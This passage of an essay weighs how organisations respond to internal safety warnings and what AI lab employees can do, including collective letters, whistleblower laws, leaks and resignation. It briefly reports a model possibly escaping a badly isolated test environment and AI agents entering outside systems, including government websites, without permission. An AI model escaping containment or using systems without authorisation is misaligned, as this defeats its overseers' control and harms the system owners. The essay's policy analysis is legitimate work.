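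The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added more hazards, again mostly neglected ones. An advisory board and an academy of environmental-health scientists helped pick the topics. The agency asked only people who had already studied a hazard extensively to write about it, so the writers had expertise and probably some prior commitment to a position. In one chapter, Marc Le Menestrel and Julian Rode examine why businesses ignored warnings and find that, in virtually every case they reviewed, the industry believed continuing was profitable. They add that culture, psychology and the regulatory setting influenced managers too, and that blaming business in hindsight often misses these mixed motives.

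In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy tried to judge the people giving warnings. They call these people Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke explains in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that they gathered cases of experts who had correctly foreseen a disaster and been ignored, including a seismologist who warned about the Fukushima nuclear plant and an accountant who warned about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. They used these cases to build a checklist, the "Cassandra Coefficient", which covers the warner, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics.

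Garber (2017) reports in a review that Clarke and Eddy's checklist has 24 factors, which an analyst weighs by judgement instead of a formula. They include whether the predicted event has ever happened, whether responsibility is so widely shared that nobody takes it, and whether the warner has an off-putting personality. Shared responsibility describes the bodies that had some say over Titan very well. The idea that people dismiss events that have never happened fits the biologists less well, since they stopped work over two such events.

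According to MIT News, Clarke also looks for experts who share their data and challenge others to prove them wrong. Kevin Esvelt did something similar when he asked David Relman to find the mistake in his argument about mirror bacteria.

The checklist's weakness is that all the past Cassandras turned out to be right, and Clarke and Eddy did not systematically compare them with experts who were just as confident and wrong. Bayesian Investor, who picks investments for a living, objects in *Book review* (2018) that thousands of competent people warn about particular companies and that the correct warnings look much like the mistaken ones. When the reviewer applied the checklist to Madoff, one of the book's own examples, ten of the 24 factors supported the warning, and the result was "somewhat low priority". Several factors also explain why people ignore a warning without making it any more likely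 to be true. For example, a rude expert may be easier to dismiss, but rudeness isn't evidence that the expert is right, so a high score may partly measure how likely a warning is to be ignored.

### A check on Exxon

The case of Exxon's climate scientists was not used to form the rule about cost and pressure, so it is a small test of that rule. In July 1977 one of the scientists, James Black, briefed the company's management committee on global warming. Acting on the danger would have threatened Exxon's main business, the harm was decades away and would fall on everyone, and regulators had not yet made inaction expensive. The rule therefore predicts that Exxon would not change, however good the science was.

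ExxonMobil's climate science was good. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), searched 32 internal documents and 72 published papers and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists built or ran, usually with academic colleagues, and the rest came from outside research. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in projections by academic and government scientists.

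Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if it matched the measured warming within statistical uncertainty. For warming per decade, 10 of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate. Several projections came from the same graph, and when the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 (83%) were accurate. They also checked how much warming each projection implied for a given amount of extra trapped heat, which corrects for wrong guesses about future emissions. On that test, 12 of the 16 were accurate.

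This method favours vague forecasts, because wide error bars make a match easier. Both graphs that failed the first test had no error bars. A separate measure, the skill score, avoids much of this problem. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on warming over time.

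In public, Exxon cast doubt on the science. A 1988 internal memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty", and in 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". Company scientists had estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the UN's climate panel reported in 1995 that it had detected a human effect. In 2004 ExxonMobil still said that uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role. It had not reached even the clear public acknowledgement step on the four-step scale.

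The paper discloses that two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits over climate damage and supported campaigns for investors to abandon fossil fuels. Their interest matters more for their account of the company's motives than for the scores, which others can check against temperature records.

The Exxon case fits the rule, but it was an easy test, because few people would have expected a briefing to make an oil company abandon oil. It also shows again that checkable evidence isn't enough, since Exxon's scientists published some of their projections in journals. A harder test would be to look for a company that made a large, lasting sacrifice without outside pressure, which would contradict the rule. Among the eight cases, OpenAI's monitoring comes closest to that.

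### False alarms and whom to believe

A mistaken warning can meet every condition that helps a correct one. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a new flu strain resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people around 1918. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that government scientists had standing, a deadline in the next flu season and a specific request to vaccinate everyone in the country. President Ford agreed and committed $135 million. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine, given to about 40 million of 200 million Americans, led to some deaths.

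To find out how common such mistakes are, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that critics had called false alarms, and found 88. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", at least 67%, that the risk was not real. Only four cases met this standard: the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was undecided.

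The researchers had published an earlier version of the work as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that they had labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating claimed statistical associations as proven causes. The objection is reasonable, but even without it, four is a minimum. If every undecided case also turned out to be a false alarm, the total would be about 33. The 88 cases were all alarms that critics had already attacked, so neither number shows what share of warnings in general are wrong.

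The definition also excludes alarms on which no regulator acted, such as the false claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism, which led some British parents to refuse it. Insiders often ask for voluntary action, as Berg's committee did.

A precaution can be sensible even if the warning is probably wrong. If it costs C and would prevent a harm of H, it is worth taking when the chance that the warning is right exceeds C ÷ H. The 1968 flu pandemic cost the United States about $3.9 billion, so on money alone the $135 million vaccination programme was worth taking on if that chance exceeded about 3.5% (135 ÷ 3,900). This ignores inflation and the deaths from vaccination, and it assumes that the vaccine would have prevented the whole loss. Shapira and Zingales' estimates imply that the PFOA incinerator was worth its cost if the warning from DuPont's medical director had more than about a 5% chance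 of being right, on the similarly generous assumption that the incinerator would have prevented all the harm.

In 1976, one adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer. Officials feared they could not distribute it in time, with some reason, because the 1957 flu had arrived before most people could be vaccinated. Still, the suggestion points to a middle course between obeying a warning and ignoring it.

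Testing a warning is usually the cheapest course between accepting it and dismissing it. Lochridge named a test that OceanGate could have run on the hull, and DuPont's scientists proposed a study of PFOA that executives put off, but Chrysler ran the date test on its own plant. An employer who runs the test doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the person asking for it is right. So the people who most deserve a hearing are those who can name a result that would change their minds, whatever their rank or manner.

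Some dangers, such as the release of a mirror bacterium, can't be tested safely. In that case, most of the researchers decided to abstain because they would give up little by doing so. Precautions against untestable dangers are much harder to judge when they require large sacrifices, and a long slowdown in AI development comes closest to that description among the eight cases.

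## What this implies for people raising safety concerns inside AI labs

An employee of an AI lab who wants something changed should first work out how much the change would demand of the people who decide. In the eight cases, persuasion was usually enough when the change demanded little of them. When it demanded a lot, someone outside usually had to impose consequences for inaction. Asking a lab to publish a test result demands little compared with asking it to hold back a flagship model for a year.

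A long slowdown is also harder to win than the changes in the earlier cases. No lab has a product agreed to be safer that it could sell instead, as DuPont had with its new refrigerants. If one lab slowed down, rivals in several countries could carry on. Managers may not be careful enough even though the worst harm might fall on everyone, including the lab's own staff and owners. Stockton Rush dived in the Titan submersible himself and still ignored his engineers.

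### Persuading managers

Talking to a manager works best when the manager can order the change and pay for it. DuPont's two ozone scientists went to a division director in 1988, and the company agreed within a week to phase out CFCs, though it also expected to profit from the replacements. At an AI lab, the closest equivalent to those replacements is monitoring, which let OpenAI keep training its strongest models using about 20% more computing power. An employee who asks managers to stop training will need much stronger evidence than one who asks for monitoring, because monitoring lets the work continue.

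Managers often do nothing when employees report a problem. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets people sue companies for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money recovered. In most cases, the employees who sued said the firm had ignored the problem they raised. Firms investigated internally in only 6% of cases and tried to cover the matter up in 10%. Employees whose managers fixed the problem had no reason to sue, so managers' overall record must be better than this.

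*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report from that month that OpenAI staff had complained of lax supervision during model tests, and that executives dismissed the complaints to protect release dates.

Many companies also offer a hotline. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (Krügel and Uhl, 2023) tested how people behave when a hotline leads to little punishment. Students in groups of three played ten rounds, choosing each time between a safe 100 points and a risky 150. Every risky choice added a 0.3% chance of wiping out the whole group's earnings. In one version, players could spend 10 points to report a colleague anonymously, and the colleague had a 50% chance of losing the extra 50 points.

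With a hotline, players used only 5.5% of their chances to report and took the risky option 56% of the time. Without a hotline, they took it 42% of the time, or 30% when a coin toss decided whether the bonus was paid. In another version, a report always cut the offender's earnings to 25 points. Players then used 27% of their chances to report, and risky choices fell to about 7%.

The game resembles an AI lab in that one person gains from a risk that everyone shares. But the stakes were a few euros, and the difference between 56% and 42% was only borderline significant. The effect of real penalties was much clearer. Krügel and Uhl also cite a field test of almost 250 firms' reporting systems, in which a fifth of attempts met an obstacle such as a dead phone line. Before relying on a hotline, an employee could reasonably ask who reads the reports and what happened after the last few.

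A written, dated request is worth making even if managers are likely to refuse it. Bruce Karrh's 1982 memo about PFOA changed nothing at DuPont at the time, but company papers like it later helped lawyers for people living near its plant. Staff who can block a release by withholding approval have more influence than those who can only advise, as Tony Nissen showed at OceanGate.

### Writing collectively

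A joint letter makes retaliation harder, because a lab can't easily fire hundreds of researchers, and it shows managers how many people share a worry. The best precedent is the Berg letter of 1974, whose signatories postponed certain experiments and asked other biologists to do the same. Neither of the best-known letters from AI staff announced a similar pause. The 2024 letter asked companies for concessions, and the 2026 statement asked a government for tools.

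Lab staff could follow Berg's example more closely, because they control their own work. For instance, several hundred researchers might promise not to work on any training run that their lab does not monitor. Colleagues could check whether they kept the promise, and managers would have to find other people to do the work. Signing such a promise would take more courage than signing a general statement. The tactic may also lose force over time, since AI already writes most of Anthropic's code.

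The comparison with 1974 is weakest when it comes to rival labs. Many of the biologists shared suppliers and a funder. An AI researcher in California can't tell whether a lab in another country is keeping to the same limit, and her managers will point this out.

Companies that slow down together also run a legal risk. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day. Lau and colleagues report that four chatbot subscribers then filed a proposed class action, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating. The suit may fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against the joint slowdown many staff want. A law requiring every lab to slow down would largely remove that objection, so it makes sense to address letters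 to legislators as well as employers.

### Reporting to a regulator

People who raise a concern inside an organisation often end up taking it outside. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020. Half of the people reported internally first, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider.

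Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only successful reports, so their figures can't show whether going outside the company improves the odds of success. They also seem to define success loosely. Their 30 cases include David Lochridge's, although OceanGate never did the testing he asked for.

A regulator can demand documents, inspect and impose fines. An insider at 3M went to the regulator about PFOA, and 3M then announced that it would phase the chemical out. Lochridge also went to a regulator about Titan, but without result.

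There is some evidence that firms behave better after such reports. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, found that accused firms misreported their finances less and were less aggressive about tax than comparison firms for at least two years afterwards. The sample was 317 large listed firms whose employees had complained to OSHA about retaliation between 2003 and 2010 (Newswise, *Whistleblowers make a difference*). Wilde thinks managers grew cautious because they expected regulators to look more closely.

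POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* notes that the sample leaves out whistleblowers who never complained to OSHA. The accused firms were also more likely than others to misreport beforehand, so part of the improvement may be a return to normal.

Evidence from financial whistleblowing is hard to apply to AI labs. Financial misreporting is illegal, and the SEC can demand a company's books, but no American agency has comparable routine powers over how a lab trains its models. A manager who expects no inspection has less reason to become cautious after an insider's report.

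### What the law protects

An employee who goes to a regulator also needs protection from dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Protections for private-sector staff generally apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only people who report lawbreaking. The table shows the main laws and proposals on AI.

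| Measure | Whom it protects | What they may report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Lab staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, with the 2019 whistleblower directive | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | In force since August 2026 |
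| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees; a version in the defence bill adds contractors | A "substantial and specific" danger to the public, or a breach of law | Proposed |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, named whistleblower protection as a key way to make the industry more transparent. SB 53, the state's AI law, followed within months. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train models, might well not have qualified. Even for those who do, the law protects a warning only if the company has broken the act itself or the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

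Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face breach to show gaps in current law. If an OpenAI employee had noticed beforehand that a model might escape its test environment and had told a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person, because a badly isolated test may break no law. Under SB 53, the employee would have had to argue that the flaw created a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

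The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report a serious danger even if it is legal. The same standard has protected federal employees for decades. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical wording as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still considering in early December. The act would help an employee who knows of a specific flaw in a specific model. It might not help someone who fears that a future model will escape human control, because an employer could argue that this danger isn't specific.

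The EU directive bans retaliation and makes the employer prove that a dismissal had some other cause. Staff may report directly to the authorities, and the European Commission runs an anonymous channel for reports about AI. They may go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. However, the directive covers only reports about breaches of EU law and offers little to people who work in California.

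Federal legislation could also leave staff with less protection than they have now. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, and SB 53 is one. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act. The groups listed whistleblower protection among other measures that deserved attention, but not among their minimum demands.

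One experiment provides a case against very broad protection. In *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), participants played employers who could break the rules, employees who could report them, and prosecutors. Protecting everyone who filed a report brought in more reports, but weak performers also filed false ones to avoid dismissal. Prosecutors then took reports less seriously, and misconduct did not fall as the researchers had predicted. Protecting only employees whose claims proved true led to far fewer false reports and less misconduct.

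Protecting only proven claims suits fraud better than AI risk. An investigator can establish that a company faked an invoice but often can't establish that a model would have caused a disaster, so this rule would leave out the people with the most serious worries. Expert staff who could assess reports quickly would be a better answer to false alarms.

Company policies cover some of what the law leaves out. In 2024 OpenAI gave up its threat to take departing employees' equity, and it runs a hotline. SB 53 requires the largest developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the main American labs signed an accord with President Trump that promises internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. An auditor who works inside a lab could be a useful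 person for staff to take concerns to. But the accord is voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own policy.

### Releasing documents

Leaked documents show outsiders what a company knew and when. Frances Haugen's release of Facebook documents in 2021 is the closest precedent, and states sued the company two years later. In New Mexico, warnings from employees that the company had ignored helped the state's case because they contradicted its public statements.

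That approach is harder to use against a lab whose chief executive says publicly that AI might escape human control. A leaked memo expressing the same fear would not show that the lab had deceived anyone. Documents would matter more if they contradicted a specific claim, for example that the lab had monitored a certain model or followed its own safety framework.

Investors may also react. *Whistle blowing target firm characteristics and economic consequences* reports that share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around public allegations of financial misconduct, and by 7.3% when the allegations concerned manipulated earnings. A lab preparing to sell shares would have reason to fear public allegations.

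Releasing lab documents can worsen the problem an employee is trying to expose, a danger that releasing Haugen's papers mostly did not carry. A file about a model's hacking ability may help hackers, and a file about training methods may help a less careful rival. American trade secrets law protects people who give confidential material to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not people who give it to a reporter. For most lab documents, an official or a lawyer is therefore the better first recipient.

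Employees also can't count on staying anonymous. Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified. The risk is probably lower than it looks from famous cases, since a source who stays hidden is less likely to become famous.

### What speaking up costs

Beri and Baker found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers they studied suffered retaliation. They give a range because the sources left some cases unclear. Harassment was the most common form, at 27–37%, followed by unjust dismissal, at 20–30%. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half and helped those of 17–30%.

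Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, read about 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies to find out who first exposed it. Employees did so in 17% of cases, more often than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

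Dey and colleagues note that the 82% figure comes from only 17 people. In their own, much larger sample, whistleblowers reported being fired in more than a third of cases and facing no retaliation in 21%. The researchers also compared whistleblowers with similar colleagues at the same firms, estimating income from the neighbourhoods where they lived. By this measure, whistleblowers' income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower one, five and ten years later. That loss is real but not ruinous, and the average expected reward of about $140,000 would cover it for roughly 20 years.

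Rewards bring people forward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they could often claim a share of recovered government money, and 14% elsewhere. Dey and colleagues studied court rulings that raised rewards in some parts of the country and found 6.9% more lawsuits there. More of the cases ended in settlements, so the extra suits were not mostly frivolous. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020), payments also increased reporting and did little to weaken people's other motives.

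Very large rewards for whistleblowers might backfire. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which managers who fear being reported stop telling staff about defects. The model isn't based on data, but the possibility deserves attention because AI labs already have competitive reasons for secrecy.

Whistleblower rewards would be hard to apply to AI because they are normally a share of a penalty, and a danger that breaks no law produces no penalty. The rewards would also have to be large. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. If a whistleblower office paid 10% to 30% of the penalty, as the SEC does, replacing that sum would require a penalty of about $7 million to $20 million.

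### Staying or leaving

The first argument for leaving is that a researcher who believes her lab is gambling with everyone's lives, and who makes its models more capable, is helping it gamble. If she stays, she may also come to accept the risk for poor reasons. In Krügel and Uhl's game, players who started with the safe option gradually moved towards the risky one as they watched others choose it. Coxon thought something similar had happened at Anthropic.

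People who leave can also speak more freely, and a resignation attracts attention, as Coxon's did. Within days Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and by the end of September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and decided not to release one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra. Coxon's resignation may have led Amodei to publish sooner. But during the same weeks the labs were disclosing more cases of AI agents entering outside systems, including government websites, without permission, and these cases better explain OpenAI's decisions.

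The argument for staying is that insiders know more and can sometimes affect a decision. Dyck and colleagues think employees are good at exposing fraud because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work. Someone who resigns loses that access, and in AI her knowledge will be out of date within months. At least 77% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied spoke up while still employed. Mack McFarland influenced DuPont's decision on CFCs from inside the company.

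A lab may also replace a worried employee with someone less worried, or not replace her at all. OceanGate had no director of engineering during Titan's last season, which shows how much one empty post can matter. Hirschman thought the threat of leaving made managers listen, but it only works until the employee goes. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks showed in September that staff at Anthropic, at least, could agree with Coxon in public and keep their jobs.

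None of these studies compares similar employees who stayed and left, so any answer about whether to leave rests on a few cases. It depends largely on the person's job. Someone who trains more capable models and has no say over their release has more reason to leave, unless the lab could easily replace her, since her departure would then barely slow it. Someone who tests models, writes safety rules or approves releases has more reason to stay, provided her work sometimes changes managers' plans. That reason is weak if she can't name a decision from the past year that she changed.

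Loyalty makes it hard for staff to judge when to resign, and the next model always seems to need someone careful working on it. Concerned staff could write down in advance what would make them leave, such as the lab dropping a particular safeguard, and show the list to a friend outside the company. Those who do leave will probably achieve more by contesting something specific, as Kokotajlo did with his exit agreement.
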